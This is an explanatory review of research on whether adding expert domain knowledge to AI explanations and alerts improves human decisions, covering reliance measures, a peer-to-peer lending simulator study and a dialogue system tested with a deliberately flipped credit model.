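# Does adding expert knowledge to AI explanations and alerts improve human decisions?

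## Expert knowledge, AI advice and how reliance is measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer model makes a prediction about a case and a person then decides what to do. For example, a loan officer sees a prediction that an applicant will default and must approve or refuse the loan. A fraud analyst sees a risk score beside a payment and releases or blocks it. AI advice is the prediction or recommendation that the person sees before making the final decision. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that researchers and policymakers have often defended this arrangement by arguing that the person will notice when the model is wrong and overrule it.

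In experiments, people often follow wrong AI advice and reject correct advice. The best-known remedy is to show them how the model reached its prediction, but this has rarely helped. Another is to add domain knowledge, meaning what experts in the field know about the task, such as a rule about debt, a warning sign of fraud or the features that dermatologists look for in a mole. Whether adding it helps depends on several quantities that can move in opposite directions, so measuring only one can give a misleading result.

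### One loan, explained two ways

In an invented example, a loan applicant earns $40,000 a year, owes $22,000, has held the same job for six years and wants to borrow another $10,000. The model predicts default. A feature-importance explanation shows how much each input affected that prediction, with a long bar for the debt, which pushed it towards default, and a shorter bar for the steady job, which pushed it towards repayment. A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the inputs that would have reversed the prediction, such as cutting the debt to under $15,000. Both explanations describe how the model behaves, so if it has learned a false pattern from its training data, they reproduce that pattern with no sign that it is false.

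Lenders also know that high debt relative to income raises default risk. This is an expert rule, a condition that experts use to link a feature of a case to a judgement. The rule doesn't depend on the model. The loan officer can divide the applicant's $22,000 debt by their $40,000 income, compare the resulting 55% with the limit experienced lenders use, and assess the applicant without using the prediction.

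The two kinds of information can look alike on a screen, since a sensible model also gives weight to debt, but they differ when the model errs. Suppose the longest bar belongs to the applicant's postcode. The officer can see that the postcode drove the prediction, but needs to know how closely postcodes are related to repayment before deciding whether this is a problem.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, put part of this contrast into mathematics. Write X for the features of the case, Ŷ for the model's prediction and Z for an explanation that a program computes from X and Ŷ. Let R be the best average payoff that an ideal decision-maker could earn with a given set of information. They prove that

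R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

The explanation adds no information beyond the features and the prediction, so any benefit to real people must come from helping them use what they can already see. But the ideal decision-maker in the proof also knows exactly how features relate to outcomes, which a novice lender does not. An expert rule supplies some of that missing knowledge. A feature-importance explanation can do so only indirectly, and only to the extent that the model has learned the relation correctly.

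Designers can deliver domain knowledge in several forms. In *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a thesis on non-expert investors, Dikmen gave some participants the knowledge in a separate display and others an AI assistant with the knowledge embedded in it. With a separate display, people have to connect the knowledge to the case themselves. A rule inside the explanation supplies part of that connection. For example, the bar for debt may carry a note that lenders treat a burden this heavy as a danger sign. A red-flag alert appears when a case meets an expert rule for danger, so people may also draw conclusions from its absence. A written argument gives the experts' reasons in prose, for one answer or for both.

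Designers can also build the experts' concepts into the model. The model first estimates, for example, whether the applicant's debt burden is heavy and whether the income is stable. It then computes its prediction from those estimates, which the loan officer can inspect. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), summarising earlier work in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, report that showing people such estimates brought their decisions closer to the model's but did not make them more accurate.

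### Performance, reliance and trust

Task performance is how good the person's final decisions are, measured by accuracy or money earned. Over-reliance means following wrong AI advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Subjective trust is how much people say they trust the AI, usually on a rating scale. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), for instance, participants rated statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale.

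Trust and reliance can differ. Someone may distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that the advice is the best on offer, to use an example from Schemmer and colleagues, or trust the adviser in general and reject one recommendation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between participants' ratings of their reliance on an AI system and their tendency to follow its recommendations was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that people can report high trust in a system because it agrees with them. A study that measures only trust therefore cannot show whether explanations improve decisions. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), for example, used a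 loan-approval simulation to compare the effects of feature importance and interactive counterfactuals on perceived trust. Lower trust is also not necessarily a bad result if the AI errs often.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, criticize the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which grades each decision by its outcome. They describe two loan applications with identical features and the same AI recommendation. One borrower defaults and the other repays, so by the usual definition it was appropriate to follow the AI in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nobody could have told the applications apart. They prefer to grade the strategy, so that a person relies appropriately by following the AI whenever it is more likely than the person to be right. This is fairer to the person, but it requires an estimate of those chances. Grading by outcome is easier for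 an experimenter who works with past loans, and over many cases the luck partly averages out.

An invented example shows why researchers need more than one of these measures. An AI makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and gets 70 right. One group of people decides with the AI's advice alone, and another also sees expert rules.

| | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions followed (of 70) | 63 | 57 |
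| Right predictions rejected | 7 | 13 |
| Wrong predictions followed (of 30) | 18 | 12 |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 12 | 18 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 75 | 75 |

A decision is correct when a person follows a right prediction or rejects a wrong one. People made 75 correct decisions both without the rules (63 + 12) and with them (57 + 18). With the rules, over-reliance fell, as people followed 40% of the wrong predictions instead of 60%. Under-reliance rose, as they rejected about 19% of the right predictions instead of 10%. They avoided six mistakes but made six new ones. An experimenter who published only the accuracy would report that the rules had no effect, while one who published only the over-reliance would report that they succeeded.

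The cancellation depends on how often the AI errs, which researchers often choose in an experiment. If people behaved as they do in the table but the AI were right on 90 cases, their accuracy would fall from 85% without rules to about 79% with them. If the AI were right on only 50 cases, their accuracy would rise from 65% to about 71%. The AI's accuracy varies by nearly this much across real experiments. Schemmer and colleagues used a model that was 86% accurate, but picked cases so that participants saw it fail half the time. Mishra and colleagues set their AI's accuracy at 75%.

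Whether the rules helped can also depend on how much money each decision involves. If each of the six wrong predictions that people newly rejected would have led them to lose $1,000 on a loan to a defaulter, and each of the six right predictions they newly rejected would have earned them $100 in interest, the rules saved a net $5,400 even though accuracy did not change.

Schoeffer and colleagues work out how the share of an AI's predictions that people follow limits the accuracy they can reach. If the AI is right 70% of the time, a person who follows 81% of its predictions, as the group without rules did, can be correct anywhere from 51% to 89% of the time. For a person who follows 69%, as the group with rules did, the range is 39% to 99%. Following the same shares at random would give average accuracies of about 62% and 58%. Both groups did better than that, the group with rules by a wider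 margin. That group was somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong, and also less willing to follow advice of either kind. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also separates how often people follow advice from how well they tell cases apart.

Two studies found trade-offs of this sort. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI playing devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, whether the AI performed well or badly. *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI* (2022) reports that expert knowledge in a lending simulator reduced reliance on wrong advice but did not change overall investing performance.

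### Deciding twice

The table doesn't show what people would have decided without the AI. Some of the 18 wrong predictions that people followed without rules may match what they would have decided anyway. In those cases, the AI failed to correct an error but didn't cause it. To identify these cases, researchers use a two-stage design from older work on human advisers. The participant first decides the case alone, then sees the AI advice, with or without extra material, and decides again.

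If the person and the AI agree at the start, the final answer reveals little about reliance, because a participant who keeps the answer may have ignored the AI altogether. Schemmer and colleagues leave these cases out. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, and four outcomes are possible:

- The person was wrong, the AI is right, and the person switches. This is correct AI reliance.
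- The person was wrong, the AI is right, and the person does not switch. This is under-reliance.
- The person was right, the AI is wrong, and the person does not switch. This is correct self-reliance.
- The person was right, the AI is wrong, and the person switches. This is over-reliance.

Two ratios measure whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. Relative AI reliance looks at cases where the person's first decision was wrong and the advice was right, and is the share in which the person switched to the right answer. Relative self-reliance looks at cases where the first decision was right and the advice was wrong, and is the share in which the person kept their answer. Both run from 0 to 1, and someone who always told right advice from wrong would score 1 on each.

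Suppose that the people in the 100-case example, deciding alone, are right on 50 of the 70 cases that the AI gets right and on 21 of the 30 that it gets wrong. Suppose also that they never change an answer that matches the AI's. Without rules, they followed 63 right predictions, 50 because they already agreed and 13 because they switched. They switched in 13 of the 20 cases where they had been wrong and the AI was right, so relative AI reliance is 65%. They also followed 18 wrong predictions. In nine of these they had made the same error themselves, and in the other nine they gave up a right answer. They kept the other 12 of their 21 right answers, so relative self-reliance is 57%. With rules, the same calculations give 35% and 86%. The changes look far larger than in the table because these measures exclude the cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start.

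Schemmer and colleagues tested the measure with 200 online participants who had to spot fake hotel reviews. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the others also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it most, a feature-importance explanation. Relative AI reliance was 30% without highlights and 39% with them, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance differed little, at 72% and 69%. Average trust was 4.45 on the seven-point scale without highlights and 4.40 with them, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the difference in behaviour. The practical gain was modest, since participants were not significantly more accurate with the AI's help than they had been alone. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations containing examples raised relative AI reliance compared with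 feature-based ones, but lowered relative self-reliance.

The design is now the norm. Raees and Papangelis found it in 20 of the 22 studies they examined, and researchers have used it for loan decisions as well as reviews and diagnoses. But Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decision-makers do not commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, and that those who do may cling to their first answer. Researchers also define over-reliance differently. If the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer are all wrong, some researchers count the case as over-reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues do not count it at all. Two papers can therefore report different rates of over-reliance for the same behaviour.

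Adding expert rules also makes reliance harder to measure. Showing the rules from the start may improve people's first decisions and leave fewer disagreements with the AI to count. If the rules appear only with the AI advice, the second decision reflects both what people learned about the applicant and what they concluded about the AI.

### Checking or persuasion

This research has two competing hypotheses about how domain knowledge affects people's use of advice. The checking hypothesis is that it gives people something to check the advice against, so they catch more of its errors. The persuasion hypothesis is that it makes any advice seem better supported, so people follow more of it, whether it is right or wrong. Both hypotheses came from an argument about explanations of the model.

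When *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) first circulated in late 2022, the prevailing finding was that explanations left over-reliance unchanged or made it worse. Many researchers attributed this to mental shortcuts. Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. People have little reason to read an explanation that takes as much work as solving the problem when they can accept the AI's answer with no effort. On this account, explanations should reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

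They tested this with mazes, in five studies with 731 participants. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI picked the correct one 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error. On small and medium mazes, the drawn path made no difference to over-reliance, although the researchers had expected a drop on the medium ones too. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, over-reliance fell. In later studies, it fell further when the explanation was easier to follow, and it also fell when a correct answer paid more.

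In 2023, Fok and Weld made the general claim that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. A path through a maze does this, as does a sentence from a trusted source that contains the answer to a factual question. Feature importance mostly does not. A model can be wrong for reasons that look plausible, and it can be right for reasons that look odd, in which case the person may reject a good answer. Fok and Weld tabulated 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In all five where the explanation allowed verification, people with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three they did, but they did just as well without the explanation. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they sorted the experiments, so the table is more an illustration of their theory than a test of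 it.

They also observe that people cannot verify an answer unless they know enough about the task to recognise a good one. An expert rule can supply some of that domain knowledge by giving a novice who sees a long bar for debt an easy comparison. But answers are easier to verify in a maze than in lending. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose the maze partly because it needs no specialist knowledge, and a path through a wall is certainly wrong. An applicant with heavy debts may still repay, so an expert rule can show that a prediction is out of line with experience but not that it is false.

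Most of the evidence for persuasion comes from explanations in words. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without examining their accuracy or logic. A review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), describes a large controlled experiment in which explanations alone increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Over-reliance was lower when sources were cited or when the wrong explanations were visibly inconsistent, as the checking hypothesis predicts.

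In the most recent test, by Mishra and colleagues, 240 participants judged used-car prices with an AI that combined assessments of the photographs and the technical specifications. The researchers arranged the cases so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, which meant that agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. Participants who were shown both assessments still followed the advice more when the two agreed, but seeing a conflict did not change their decisions. Separately, written explanations led people to follow more of the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy also rose, as it tends to when people follow more advice from an AI that is right three times in four. An expert rule that agrees with the prediction could have a similar effect. If the rule and the model both use the applicant's debt, their agreement partly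 counts the same fact twice.

People seem willing to check an AI's claims when the evidence is available. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 participants an AI's verdicts on factual claims and let them open the documents behind each verdict. Participants rated the documents the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. Those who reported less trust in the AI said they relied more on the documents, while those who reported more trust said they relied more on its explanations. This is a correlation between self-reported measures, but it suggests a problem for the checking hypothesis, because the people most at risk of over-reliance may be the least inclined to check.

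Researchers can tell the hypotheses apart if a study reports reliance on right and wrong advice separately. Checking should lower the share of wrong advice that people follow and leave the share of right advice steady or higher. Persuasion should raise both. If both fall, people have become warier of the AI in general. Vasconcelos and colleagues note this side effect in earlier work on cognitive forcing, which uses techniques that make people think before they accept an AI's answer. These techniques reduced reliance on right predictions as well as wrong ones. With the rules in the 100-case example, people also followed less of both, but the drop was 20 percentage points for wrong advice and about nine for right advice, so they did some checking as well as becoming warier.

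## A peer-to-peer lending simulator with expert knowledge added

At the University of Waterloo, Murat Dikmen and Catherine Burns added domain knowledge to AI explanations for people with little financial expertise. Dikmen's thesis covers two experiments. In the first, 100 people gave their views of an AI used in credit approval. In the second, 60 people invested in a peer-to-peer lending simulator with the help of an AI assistant. Dikmen and Burns's 2022 article, *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI*, also describes the investing task. The thesis and the article agree on one result and differ on two others.

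### Lending to strangers

In peer-to-peer lending, individuals lend to each other through a website, without a bank. The website charges a fee, lists loan applications and gives each one a credit grade. Lenders choose which loans to fund, collect the interest and bear the loss if a borrower stops paying. *Determinants of Default in P2P Lending* (Serrano-Cinca, Gutiérrez-Nieto and López-Palacios, 2015) explains why choosing loans is hard for amateurs. Borrowers know more than lenders do about whether they can and will repay. A bank has its customers' histories and employs people to assess risk, but a private lender has only a short online profile. The loans also have no collateral, and some lenders know little about credit.

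Serrano-Cinca and colleagues analysed 24,449 three-year loans made between 2008 and 2011 through LendingClub, the largest American platform at the time. Borrowers defaulted on 10.9% of them. The default rate rose from 5.6% for loans with the best grade to 38.2% for those with the worst, and it was 21.9% for small-business loans. Other signs of default were much weaker. Borrowers who defaulted spent an average of 13.5% of their monthly income on non-mortgage debt payments, compared with 12.8% for those who repaid. The expert rule that heavy debt raises default risk held on average, but the two groups' debt burdens overlapped almost entirely. Applicants' time in their current job, which lenders often consider, made no significant difference.

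A default also costs far more than a good loan earns. A three-year loan of $1,000 at 11% earns about $179 in interest if the borrower makes every payment, so one default at the start can cancel the interest from five or six good loans. Lenders recover little after a default. *Reintermediation in FinTech* (Balyuk and Davydenko, 2023) cites a recovery rate of 1.63% for most of the loans that Prosper, another American platform, wrote off between mid-2009 and 2014.

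Amateurs may also have to compete with professionals. Vallee and Zeng (2019), in *Marketplace Lending*, found that sophisticated investors systematically outperformed the others. According to the Foster School of Business' *Marketplace lending*, a summary of that study, these investors can buy a good loan within seconds, often leaving only mediocre or risky ones for everyone else. On the Chinese platform Renrendai, a quarter of loans were fully funded within 42 seconds. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *User Interface and Firsthand Experience in Retail Investing*, found that loans with higher interest rates filled faster there. Credit ratings made no difference to the speed, although they helped to predict which loans would fail. Lenders had less reason to consider the ratings because Renrendai guaranteed the principal. Avoiding the loans rated as high risk would have raised a lender's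 annual return by only about one percentage point.

Lenders gain some of the knowledge they lack through experience. Renrendai's lenders took more time and avoided high-risk loans after one of their own loans defaulted, but other people's defaults had almost no effect on them. Lenders can also learn the wrong lesson. A study of a business-lending platform, described in the University of Bremen's *Neue Aufsatzpublikation in Review of Managerial Science*, found that investors stopped funding new loans after a default, which left their money less diversified and worsened their balance of risk and return.

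### Mapping what a lender needs to know

Dikmen used work domain analysis to find out what AI explanations lacked. This method maps the purposes, limits and resources of a kind of work, and is the first phase of cognitive work analysis, a framework for designing systems that people work with. *Context and Complexity in Telemedicine Evaluation* notes that analysts typically carry it out before an organisation develops or buys a system, but Dikmen applied it to existing forms of explanation.

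*Work Domain Analysis* (Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan, 2005) contrasts the method with task analysis, which describes the steps people take. A task analysis of a household might record that the family comes in through the front door, while a work domain analysis would record where all the doors and windows are, and so would also cover the day somebody forgets the keys. The method suits situations that designers did not foresee, and mistakes by an AI assistant are often unforeseen.

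The map usually has five levels. In the table below, the lending entries are an illustration and do not come from Dikmen's analysis.

| Level | What it describes | Example from lending |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purposes | What the work is for | Earn a return on savings |
| Values and priority measures | How to judge progress | Interest earned compared with money lost to defaults |
| Purpose-related functions | What has to happen | Judge whether each borrower can repay |
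| Object-related processes | What the resources can and cannot do | The application gives the income that the borrower claims, which may be wrong |
| Physical objects | The resources themselves | The application, the credit report, the money |

For any entry, the level above gives the reason for it and the level below gives the means. For example, a lender uses the figures in an application to judge whether the borrower can repay, and does this to keep losses below the interest earned. Naikar and colleagues use a household example to show how such knowledge applies to new cases. A family wants to keep its spending below its income. It earns $500 a week and spends $450, and one member is considering a hobby that costs $100 a week. Anyone who knows the aim and the figures can see that the family can't afford the hobby, even if it has no rule about hobbies.

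A feature-importance explanation covers very little of this map. It does not connect a borrower's income to their ability to pay, or show that the income figure may be unreliable. A designer can use the map to find these missing connections and add them to the explanation.

Naikar and colleagues also distinguish work that depends mostly on physical laws, such as running an industrial plant, from work that depends mostly on people's intentions and conventions. Lending is closer to the second kind, which helps explain why expert rules about borrowers have so many exceptions.

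In the first experiment, Dikmen added domain knowledge found in this way to an AI's explanations and studied how 100 online participants perceived the AI in a credit-approval setting. The thesis abstract reports some improvement in perceptions and adds that contextual factors mattered, but it doesn't specify which perceptions or which factors. To tell whether the added knowledge helped people check the AI's advice or only persuaded them to accept it, Dikmen needed a task in which people acted on the advice and the AI was sometimes wrong.

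### How an alert could expose a wrong prediction

The loan and the alert in this example are invented. An applicant wants to borrow $12,000 for three years to open a café and states an annual income of $66,000. The AI assistant predicts that the applicant will repay the loan. Its explanation shows a long bar for income, which pushed the prediction towards repayment, and a short bar for the purpose of the loan, which pushed it towards default. This looks reasonable to a novice.

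Suppose the novice reads in a red-flag alert beside the prediction that the loan is for a new business, and that experienced lenders check whether the borrower could repay if the business earned nothing. The novice opens the application and finds that $30,000 of the stated income is what the applicant expects to earn from the café. The rest is a salary of $36,000, or $3,000 a month. Existing debts cost $1,100 a month and the new loan would add about $390. These payments would take 27% of the stated income, which the model used, but about half of the salary. The novice refuses the loan, and if the applicant would have defaulted, the alert has prevented a case of over-reliance.

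The feature-importance explanation alone could not have exposed this error, because a sensible model would also weight income heavily. The alert helped by giving the novice a question to answer from the application. An alert with only the words "new business: high risk" would have left the novice to choose between two verdicts, with no way to tell which was better.

The same alert would appear even if the applicant's salary were large enough to cover the loan. In the LendingClub data, 78% of small-business borrowers repaid, so a novice who refused every flagged loan would mostly turn away good borrowers.

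### Three groups of investors

In the second experiment, all 60 participants made investing decisions with an AI assistant. Dikmen gave one group domain knowledge on a separate display and embedded it in the assistant for another group. The remaining participants had no access to this knowledge.

The separate display did not change the assistant, so comparing the group that saw it with the group without domain knowledge shows the effect of the extra information. If people do better with the display, they may have used it to check the assistant. They may also have become better judges of loans and paid less attention to the assistant, whether it was right or wrong.

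Comparing the embedded version with the assistant without domain knowledge measures the effect of the whole redesign. People might use the advice better because they understand more about lending, or follow it more often because the assistant now looks like an expert.

If both groups that had the knowledge saw the same content, comparing them shows whether it matters where the knowledge appears. Embedded knowledge is easier to apply to the case, but if domain knowledge mainly persuades people, they will probably follow more of the assistant's wrong advice when the knowledge is part of that advice.

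Where information appears on a page can matter a great deal. In an experiment by Liao and colleagues, some participants saw a loan website on which the credit rating was larger, orange instead of black, and in a more prominent place. They paid more attention to the rating and were less likely to choose high-risk loans than participants who saw the original page, which contained the same information.

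The thesis abstract does not report this comparison for Dikmen's experiment. It reports that the two groups with domain knowledge, taken together, relied less on the AI when it was incorrect and performed better at the task. That combined result could look the same if only one version worked. Since everyone had the assistant, the experiment also cannot show whether people with domain knowledge would have done as well without any AI.

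Dikmen also analysed interviews with the participants, who had formed different ideas of how the AI worked and used it in different ways when making decisions. A group average may therefore combine people who checked the assistant's predictions with people who used it differently.

### Two accounts of the results

The abstracts of the thesis and the 2022 article both report that people with domain knowledge relied less on the AI when it was wrong. The thesis abstract reports improved performance, but the article's abstract reports no effect on overall investing performance. The thesis abstract also describes the effect on people's perceptions of the AI as limited, while the article's abstract reports lower trust.

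The two descriptions may differ on trust only in emphasis. Both could be accurate if participants rated the AI on several scales and only their trust fell.

The difference over performance is harder to explain. The two accounts may measure performance differently, since the number of correct decisions and the money earned can move in opposite directions. Suppose that every small-business loan in the LendingClub data was for $1,000 at 11%, and that lenders lost the full amount in each default. Refusing a group of loans would save money if more than about 15% of them would have defaulted. A lender who refused all the small-business loans would be wrong about 78% of the borrowers but would still save money. The accounts may also use different comparisons between the groups or different statistical tests.

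We can't tell from either abstract whether people also relied less on the AI when it was right. If they did, the gains and losses may have cancelled out, as in the 100-case example, which would fit the lower trust and unchanged overall performance reported in the article. If they followed correct advice as often as before, their performance should have improved, as the thesis abstract reports. We also can't tell how large any of the differences were, and with 60 people in three groups, the study could reliably detect only fairly large ones.

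Balyuk and Davydenko similarly found that catching some of a model's mistakes did not lead to higher returns among real lenders on Prosper. Since 2013, Prosper's software has assessed and priced every loan. Individuals supply less than 10% of the money. Most investors are passive and let the software choose their loans, but a minority are active and pick their own. Prosper's model ignores where borrowers live, so it misses the effects of natural disasters. Active investors avoided borrowers in the affected areas, while passive investors did not, but the active investors earned no more on average. Balyuk and Davydenko attribute this partly to Prosper's random assignment of loans to separate pools for active and passive institutions, which stops the active ones from taking the best loans first. Active investors also funded nearly all the loans on offer, so the ones they avoided made up a small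 part of the total.

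## A dialogue system that gives expert arguments about credit and diabetes

In Dikmen's lending simulator, people with domain knowledge relied less on the AI when it was wrong. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding*, Feustel, Schindler and colleagues (2025), a group led from Ulm University in Germany, built a chat system that explains a model's predictions and offers arguments about lending or diabetes. In the lending scenario, by contrast, people who received the arguments agreed more with a model that the researchers had trained to be wrong. The researchers suspect that the arguments made bad predictions look credible. The result comes from 13 conversations with people who chose to see the arguments.

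### From a bar chart to an argument

A person fills in a form with details such as the size and length of the loan they want, and a model predicts whether a bank would accept the application. The person can then type questions about the prediction to a chat system called Athena, which builds its replies from templates and stored texts.

If the person asks for the reasons, Athena shows a bar chart of feature importance. Each bar shows one feature's Shapley value, which is its share of the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction. A program calculates these values by adding the features one at a time, recording how much each one moves the prediction, and averaging the results over every possible order.

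In an invented case with two features, the model's average estimate of the chance of approval is 50%. This applicant's savings alone would raise it to 60%, the loan amount alone would lower it to 40%, and the two together give 55%. The savings add 10 points if they are counted first and 15 if they are counted second, so their Shapley value is the average, 12.5. The loan amount's Shapley value is −7.5. The two values sum to 5, the difference between 55% and 50%.

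The researchers linked each feature to a general claim, such as "savings are relevant for getting credit". Each claim is the root of an argument tree, in which every other argument supports or attacks the one above it. The branch below paraphrases arguments about loan duration from *Automatic Generation of Structured Domain Knowledge for Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Schindler, Feustel and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group.

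- The duration of a loan is relevant for getting credit.
  - Supporting: shorter loans are less risky for lenders.
    - Supporting: they leave less time in which the borrower could default.
    - Attacking: longer loans make the repayments easier to manage.
      - Attacking: longer loans leave more time for something unforeseen to happen.

When someone asks for an argument, Athena picks one at random from those linked to the claim. Further questions lead down the branch and then back up, without repeating an argument. The root claim has no direction, so a bar leads to the same tree whether it shows a push towards approval or rejection. The choice of argument also doesn't depend on the applicant's figures or on whether the prediction is right. People have to compare the argument with the bar chart themselves.

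The arguments came from two sets of documents. The first was public articles and websites, but the credit articles rarely addressed questions such as why savings matter, and the diabetes material was too technical for most readers. So for the second set, the researchers asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini to write short answers to such questions, and checked the sources by hand. Software then extracted argumentative sentences from both sets, grouped them by feature and arranged them into trees.

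The trees needed editing. In the earlier paper, five people judged dialogues about credit, and Schindler and colleagues counted 57% of the arguments from automatically built trees as coherent, compared with 95% from trees built by hand. The automatic trees also contained almost no attacking arguments, while the handmade ones had about as many attacking as supporting. For the 2025 experiment, the researchers simplified the wording, removed irrelevant arguments, moved others and corrected the labels for support and attack. This left 52 arguments about credit and 60 about diabetes. Feustel and colleagues don't report how many were attacks or mention a lender or doctor among the people who checked the arguments. The expert knowledge in them is secondhand, taken from websites and language models.

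After showing the bar chart, Athena offers to explain why the most influential feature is relevant. In one conversation, that feature was the checking account, and the person accepted the offer and read that lenders like to see income paid directly into the account. The person then asked how the loan's duration affected the decision, but Athena gave an argument about the loan's purpose.

### The first trial

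The researchers added this prompt because people had made little use of the arguments in an earlier version. *Enhancing Model Transparency* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2024) tested that version with 32 people. Each person held one conversation about credit and one about their chances of surviving the Titanic, with arguments available in one of the two. The researchers took the Titanic arguments from academic literature and checked the credit arguments, which ChatGPT wrote.

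The researchers gave half of the participants a model they had trained on flipped labels. In the credit data, for example, they marked every good borrower as bad and every bad borrower as good. This model learns real patterns but predicts the opposite outcome. If savings make repayment more likely, its bar chart shows them counting towards rejection. An argument that savings reassure lenders would contradict the chart, so an attentive participant could notice that something is wrong with the model.

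One participant questioned the explanations for the flipped model, which had accepted an application for a €14,680 loan. The chart showed the large amount counting in the application's favour, but when the participant asked why, Athena replied that larger loans are riskier for lenders. The participant then asked whether the colours of the bars should be reversed. Athena could not handle this objection, so it offered further explanation and then ran out of arguments about the amount. Later the participant asked why savings counted against the application, and Athena replied that savings help applicants. When the participant asked with some irritation why the bar was negative, Athena gave another argument in favour of savings.

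The checking hypothesis predicts this, but the group averages didn't show it. Participants rated their agreement with the system's decisions from 1 to 5. They gave the flipped model 2.50 and the correct one 3.75, so they could tell the two apart. They requested arguments in only 14 of the 32 conversations where these were available, and only five of the 14 involved the flipped model. Average agreement with the flipped model was 2.60 in those five conversations and 2.48 in its other conversations. Its plausibility ratings were 3.40 and 2.44, a larger difference but still not statistically significant. According to the abstract, though, people tended to evaluate the model more effectively when domain knowledge was integrated.

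The researchers had expected arguments to lower the ratings of the flipped model. They thought participants might have rated the whole chat system, because Athena had both made and explained the predictions. In the 2025 experiment, a separate form gave the prediction and Athena only explained it.

### Eighty people, two scenarios and two models

For the larger experiment, Feustel and colleagues recruited 80 native English speakers in the UK, with an average age of 41. They changed the topic from the Titanic to diabetes risk, which most people know less about and might need more help with. The diabetes model used age, body mass index, blood pressure, skin thickness, glucose and insulin, and the form gave a simple reference range for each.

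Each participant had one conversation about credit and one about diabetes, with arguments available in only one of them. The researchers varied which scenario had the arguments and whether that conversation came first or second. Half of the participants used a correctly trained model in both scenarios, and the other half used a flipped one. After each conversation, participants rated two statements from 1 to 5: that they agreed with the prediction system's decisions, and that the decisions were plausible.

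The researchers predicted that arguments would raise both ratings for the correct model and lower them for the flipped one. The table gives the average agreement, with the number of conversations in brackets. "With arguments" means the participant received at least one argument.

| Scenario | Model | Without arguments | With arguments | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Flipped | 3.30 (27) | 4.15 (13) | 0.03 |
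| Credit | Correct | 3.56 (25) | 3.67 (15) | 0.98 |
| Diabetes | Flipped | 3.13 (23) | 3.12 (17) | 0.93 |
| Diabetes | Correct | 3.62 (24) | 4.19 (16) | 0.22 |
| Both | Flipped | 3.22 (50) | 3.57 (30) | 0.37 |
| Both | Correct | 3.59 (49) | 3.94 (31) | 0.48 |

Only the first row shows a significant difference, and it is in the opposite direction from the prediction. In the diabetes scenario, agreement with the correct model was higher with arguments, as predicted, but the difference could easily be due to chance. (An appendix to the paper swaps the two diabetes averages for the correct model, but only the order given here matches the pooled figures.) When the researchers combined the scenarios, they found no significant effect for either model. None of the differences in plausibility remained significant after correction. For the flipped credit model, the plausibility rating was 3.33 without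 arguments and 4.08 with them (corrected p = 0.09).

Even without arguments, participants hardly distinguished the two models. Their average agreement was 3.22 for the flipped model and 3.59 for the correct one, a much smaller gap than in the first trial. Most people know that women were more likely than men to survive the Titanic, so a flipped model is easy to spot there, but fewer know how a bank weighs the length of a loan or how insulin levels relate to diabetes.

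### Who received the arguments

The researchers decided which conversations would have arguments available, but the participants chose whether to look at them, and did so in 61 of those 80 conversations. The other 19 were put in the "without arguments" group, together with the 80 conversations that had no arguments available. The table therefore compares people who chose to see arguments with a mix of people who chose not to and people who were not offered any.

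This could produce the main result even if the arguments had no effect on anyone. There were 40 conversations about credit with the flipped model. If arguments were available in half of them, as the balanced design implies, 13 of the 20 people with access to them received arguments and seven did not. Suppose these seven disliked the prediction, lost interest in the conversation and gave an average agreement of 2.5. Given the reported averages, the 20 people with access to arguments and the 20 without would then both have averaged about 3.6. The difference between 3.30 and 4.15 would come entirely from how the researchers sorted the conversations.

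Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres show in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that such sorting can bias a result in any direction and by any amount. In a demonstration with 1,234 online participants, some read that Donald Trump had named a Colorado judge as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This lowered support for keeping the judge in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. The researchers then divided participants by how far they placed the judge from themselves on a political scale. Participants had stated their own position before the news but placed the judge after it. The news now seemed to raise support by 0.26 points among those who had placed the judge close to themselves and to lower it by 0.46 among the others. Neither estimate was sound, because the news had changed where people placed the judge, and so who counted as close.

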